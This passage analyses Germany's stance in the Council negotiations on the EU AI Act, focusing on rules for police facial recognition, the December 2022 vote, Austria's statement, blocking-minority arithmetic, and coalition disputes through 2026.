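| Real-time identification in public spaces | Exclusion under EU law | Banned for law enforcement, with exceptions |
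| Retrospective identification | No exclusion under EU law | Allowed as high-risk, with safeguards |
| Lie detectors used by authorities | Ban | High-risk |
| Emotion recognition used by authorities | Ban | Banned only at work and in education |
| Predicting whether a person will offend | Ban | Partly banned, for instance where based on personality traits |

### The German police bills

The AI Act lets member states adopt stricter rules on both kinds of identification, so the coalition could still have kept its promise at home. On 13 March 2024, the day the Parliament approved the Act, AlgorithmWatch's jointly signed *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024) urged the Bundestag to ban remote biometric identification. The coalition parties agreed that they did not want to use the remaining loopholes, according to heise online's *Data protection amendment*. But that autumn, after a knife attack in Solingen,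 they passed a bill in the Bundestag that would have let federal police compare suspects' faces with pictures on the internet. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, refused its consent.

The CDU/CSU and SPD government that took office in 2025 returned to the idea. Mysterium VPN, a seller of privacy software, describes a draft § 98d under which investigators could compare footage of a crime with all publicly available images on the internet. The draft requires a prosecutor's order in each case, limits the search to existing data and excludes live matching with webcams. It makes the same distinction between live and retrospective identification as Germany's comments of 2022, but it allows much more than a comparison with a police database, since most people with a picture online have never been suspected of anything.

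The ministry says it will not build a new database for this. That assurance matters legally because the AI Act bans facial recognition databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. But it is hard to see how software could search so many images quickly without first indexing the faces in them.

junge Welt's *Staat scannt Verhalten* reports that another federal bill, from 2026, would widen the powers of the BKA and the Federal Police and includes video surveillance with AI. Mannheim has tested such surveillance since 2018 and Hamburg since 2023. Software that only looks for conspicuous behaviour does not identify anyone, so the AI Act's rules on real-time and retrospective identification do not apply to it until the police use the pictures to identify someone.

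## The vote of 6 December 2022 and Germany's influence

Ten days after the date on Germany's last written comments, its representative in Coreper supported a text that left several German requests unmet, including proposed bans on lie detectors and crime prediction. Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022) reported that Germany still hoped for some changes to the details.

The ministers unanimously approved the general approach in public session on 6 December 2022. On this item, the Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2023) contain only the result and written statements by Germany and Austria. They do not include what Volker Wissing, whose ministry represented Germany in that formation, or any other minister said. Germany's three-sentence statement is therefore the best evidence of what it wanted on record that day.

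### Germany's three sentences

Germany's statement began by saying that it "supports the text presented by the Presidency", and attached no condition to that support. Germany's yes counted in full, and the statement gave it no right to withdraw its vote. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion the opposition tabled in the Bundestag the following July, described this as limited consent, in which the government had reserved further changes. That description is misleading about the vote, but the opposition was right that Germany had signalled some dissatisfaction.

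Germany then wrote that it "sees some need for improvements on certain aspects" and referred to its comments of 8 November. The English wording is a courtesy translation and is slightly stronger than the German original, in which the government saw "Verbesserungspotential", or room for improvement. The Council of the EU printed the original in its record of the November Coreper meeting.

Germany did not name any of these aspects in its statement, so a reader could not tell from it alone that Germany wanted some rules to be stricter and others looser. The statement did not mention biometrics, so any call for tighter limits on facial recognition appears only in the comments. The comments also include the request not to rule out retrospective identification, and the Bundesregierung (2023) confirmed in a written answer to Die Linke, the Left party, that the statement covered this request too.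 The statement is therefore poor evidence that Germany was insisting on a stricter ban.

Finally, Germany said it trusted that the other negotiators would give these points "serious and careful consideration" in the trilogues, which is a weaker request than asking them to change the text. The Presidency's mandate for those talks was the text that Germany had just supported.

A short statement was convenient because the comments already existed and the ministries did not have to agree on which points to highlight. But naming the proposed bans would have done Germany little harm in Brussels and given the government something to show its critics at home. On the day of the vote, AlgorithmWatch complained that the text contained "lavish exemptions for security agencies" and broke the government's promises on fundamental rights.

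### Austria's twelve points

Austria also supported the text, "in a spirit of overall compromise", but listed twelve concerns. Its statement does not appear in the November Coreper record, where Germany's is the only one on the AI Act.

Six of Austria's points concerned regulatory sandboxes. It objected, for example, that the text set no maximum period for keeping personal data in a sandbox and exempted participants from fines. Austria also wanted people to learn what part AI had played in a decision about them, such as a credit rating, and how the system worked.

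On biometrics, Austria called the partial ban on real-time identification by law enforcement insufficient. It wanted a general ban for all purposes, with exceptions only in specific and proportionate cases that serve the public interest. It also wanted to prohibit emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as a rule. The German version of Austria's statement, *AT Protokollerklärung*, which an Austrian consumer information site published, omits the words "real-time" and "remote". This makes it sound broader, but it refers to the same article of the draft, which covered only real-time systems. Austria did not mention retrospective identification in either version.

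Austria's statement is hard to reconcile with the claim by the FDP's Svenja Hahn that "only Germany" opposed biometric surveillance in the Council. Austria's conservatives and Greens governed together at the time, so the statement also shows that a coalition can list its concerns in public. It is unclear whether the longer list persuaded anyone. Austria had also voted yes, so other governments had no more need to accommodate it than to accommodate Germany.

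### Did the coalition's quarrels cost Germany influence?

The CDU/CSU argued in its motion that disagreement affected every part of AI policy and had a "massively negative" effect on Germany's influence in Brussels (translated from German). It cited the division of work among three ministries as evidence. According to the motion, Wissing had failed to press for innovation because the ministries disagreed, and Germany had lost valuable time. CDU/CSU members had twice written to him with proposals.

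The motion does not name a provision that Germany lost because its ministries disagreed. The CDU/CSU also judged Germany's influence by its own aim of lighter rules for companies, while Germany had often asked the Council for stricter ones. A government that doesn't press for lighter rules may be too divided to do so, or it may not want them.

In its August 2023 answer to Die Linke, the government did not address the accusation of lost influence, but it described a deliberate strategy. It said Germany had agreed to the general approach and based its position in the further talks on that text and the improvements implied by the statement. Because compromises came up at short notice in the trilogue, the government would settle its view on each as it arose.

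This is a reasonable way to negotiate, since a government that rejects every preliminary text it partly dislikes will delay laws it wants. But the strength of this defence depends on the results of the negotiations.

### What Germany got into the text

| Germany's request or concern | Text adopted on 6 December 2022 |
|---|---|
| "Elements of autonomy" in the definition of AI | Adopted |
| No EU ban on retrospective identification | No ban |
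| Worry about two people having to verify each biometric match | Exception where this would be disproportionate under EU or national law |
| Deletion of the filter for high-risk systems | Filter kept, but with fewer exemptions |
| No power for the Commission to remove high-risk uses | Power kept |
| Freedom to set national rules on AI at work | Not included |
| Exclusion of real-time identification in public spaces | Ban for law enforcement only, with exceptions |
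| Bans on lie detectors and crime prediction by authorities | No bans |

Germany was fairly successful where it wanted to leave the police more freedom, but had little success where it wanted to restrict them. Other governments had similar wishes about policing, so Germany's successes do not prove that it influenced the outcome.

The failures do not fit the CDU/CSU's explanation very well either. Germany asked twice for national rules on AI at work, with clear reasons, and still did not get them. It had also proposed the ban on lie detectors by September, so lateness is at most part of the explanation. On the high-risk filter, Germany contradicted itself within a single document, yet the Presidency moved some way towards its position. If incoherence had been the main problem, one would expect Germany to have had more success on AI at work than on the filter.

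The official record of the Coreper meeting on 18 November does not settle the question, because apart from Germany's statement it contains only one sentence on the AI Act, noting that the committee had prepared the item for ministers. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on fuller minutes, which the journalists obtained with more than 100 other internal documents. According to these minutes, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence from the Act "must be maintained at all costs". The article, which is mainly about France, reports no German intervention at that meeting.

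Germany looks unfocused compared with France, which made one clear demand while Germany referred to a whole set of comments. But France was defending words already in the draft, which is easier than adding new ones. According to Maggiore and colleagues, eight governments also later backed France's position: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

### Could Germany have blocked the text?

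Germany had about 83 million of the EU's 447 million inhabitants, or 18.6%. To block the text on the basis of population, opposing states had to represent more than 35% of inhabitants, or about 156 million people. Germany therefore needed at least three partners with a combined population of over 73 million.

Maggiore and colleagues found governments' positions in the minutes of later meetings, mostly from autumn 2023. These positions give a rough idea of who might have joined Germany in demanding stricter limits on the police. Spain called predictive policing "an important tool", and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland held similar views. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia criticised extending a ban on emotion recognition to law enforcement. Several governments wanted to allow real-time facial recognition for more crimes, and Greece wanted to exempt prisons and border zones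 from any ban.

In all, 19 governments supported looser rules for the police or security services on at least one of these points. That leaves Germany and seven others: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland and Slovenia.

| States voting against | Number | Share of EU population | Enough to block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Austria | 2 | 21% | No |
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47% | No, one state short |
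| Germany and the seven others | 8 | 33% | No |
| France and its eight supporters on national security | 9 | 43% | Yes |

Even if all seven had joined Germany, which is unlikely, they would have fallen short. This calculation is rough, because governments change their minds, and one that wants a national security exemption may still accept a ban on lie detectors. But it suggests that even a united German government could not have forced stricter police rules on the Council. It could still have tried to persuade the others, and here the CDU/CSU's complaint about lost time is stronger, because a government that settles its position late has less time to find partners.

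A blocking minority would have been easier to assemble for lighter rules on companies, which the CDU/CSU wanted. Germany, France and Italy would have needed only one more state, of any size. If division weakened Germany's leverage in 2022, it most likely did so on this issue, but only if France and Italy would have joined Germany.

### The reservations in the trilogue

In August 2023, about two months into the trilogue, the German government told Die Linke that it was arguing for rights for people affected by AI, as it had in September 2022, even though such rights departed from ordinary product regulation.

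It also defended its position on retrospective identification, arguing that this did not depart from the coalition agreement because the parties had rejected biometric capture "for surveillance purposes". It added that any use by German authorities would need a constitutional legal basis. It did not address the agreement's separate promise to have EU law exclude biometric recognition in public spaces.

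Die Linke asked whether the government supported treating emotion recognition as high-risk or had pushed for a ban. The government replied that it was still coordinating its position, although Germany had proposed banning public authorities from using such systems almost a year earlier. It was also still examining how to distinguish between high-risk systems, after asking the Council in 2022 to delete the filter.

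Perhaps the government did not want to disclose its position during negotiations. The Parliament had also adopted new proposals in June for the ministries to discuss. But if the ministries had reopened these questions, Germany could hardly pursue the wishes it had recorded in December. This is better evidence for the CDU/CSU's case than anything in its motion.

The final AI Act includes some of what Germany wanted. Article 2(11) lets member states keep or adopt rules on AI at work that are more favourable to employees, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The Parliament had asked for both, so Germany may have contributed little. Still, the outcome supports the view that a government can accept a Council text and get some of what it wants later, provided the Parliament wants it too.

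### The disputes of 2024 and 2026

In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy called for a code of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which many AI applications run (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported on their joint paper). Germany had lacked such large partners on police rules. Despite their support and Germany's clear demand, the final Act contains binding rules for foundation models.

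After the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, the coalition argued in public about whether to accept it. Europe.Table reported on 12 January 2024 that the FDP's Hahn opposed the rules on biometric recognition in public spaces, while the party also wanted to ease the Act's requirements. By 29 January the Chancellery had stepped in, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). The SPD and the Greens supported the deal, Wissing's ministry resisted it, and other governments were waiting for Germany.

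They had good reason to wait, because France also had doubts. Germany and France together had almost 34% of the EU's population, so two more states with a little over 1% between them could have completed a blocking minority.

Wissing announced Germany's support on 30 January. He called the result "an acceptable compromise" and claimed improvements for small and medium-sized companies (Mangin, *Artificial intelligence*). But according to Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU*, he was isolated among his coalition partners and had to drop his reservations. The ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February. A source told Agence Europe that the text had few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement with European*), so it is doubtful that the delay gained Germany much.

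The 2024 episode makes the CDU/CSU's account of 2022 more plausible, because it shows that the coalition's ministries could remain divided until days before a vote. It does not show that they were equally divided in November 2022, when Germany's support was in place more than two weeks before the ministers met. The decisions also differed, since governments had to accept or reject a finished law in 2024 but were agreeing on a starting position in 2022.

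CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* reports that in 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz of the CDU wanted to relax the Act for industrial AI, while SPD members of the Bundestag urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose this. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported in May that Germany had again hoped for more improvements but intended to approve the result. The dispute shows that such splits also occur under a CDU chancellor and without the earlier coalition's two lead ministries, but it does not show how much influence Germany lost in 2022.
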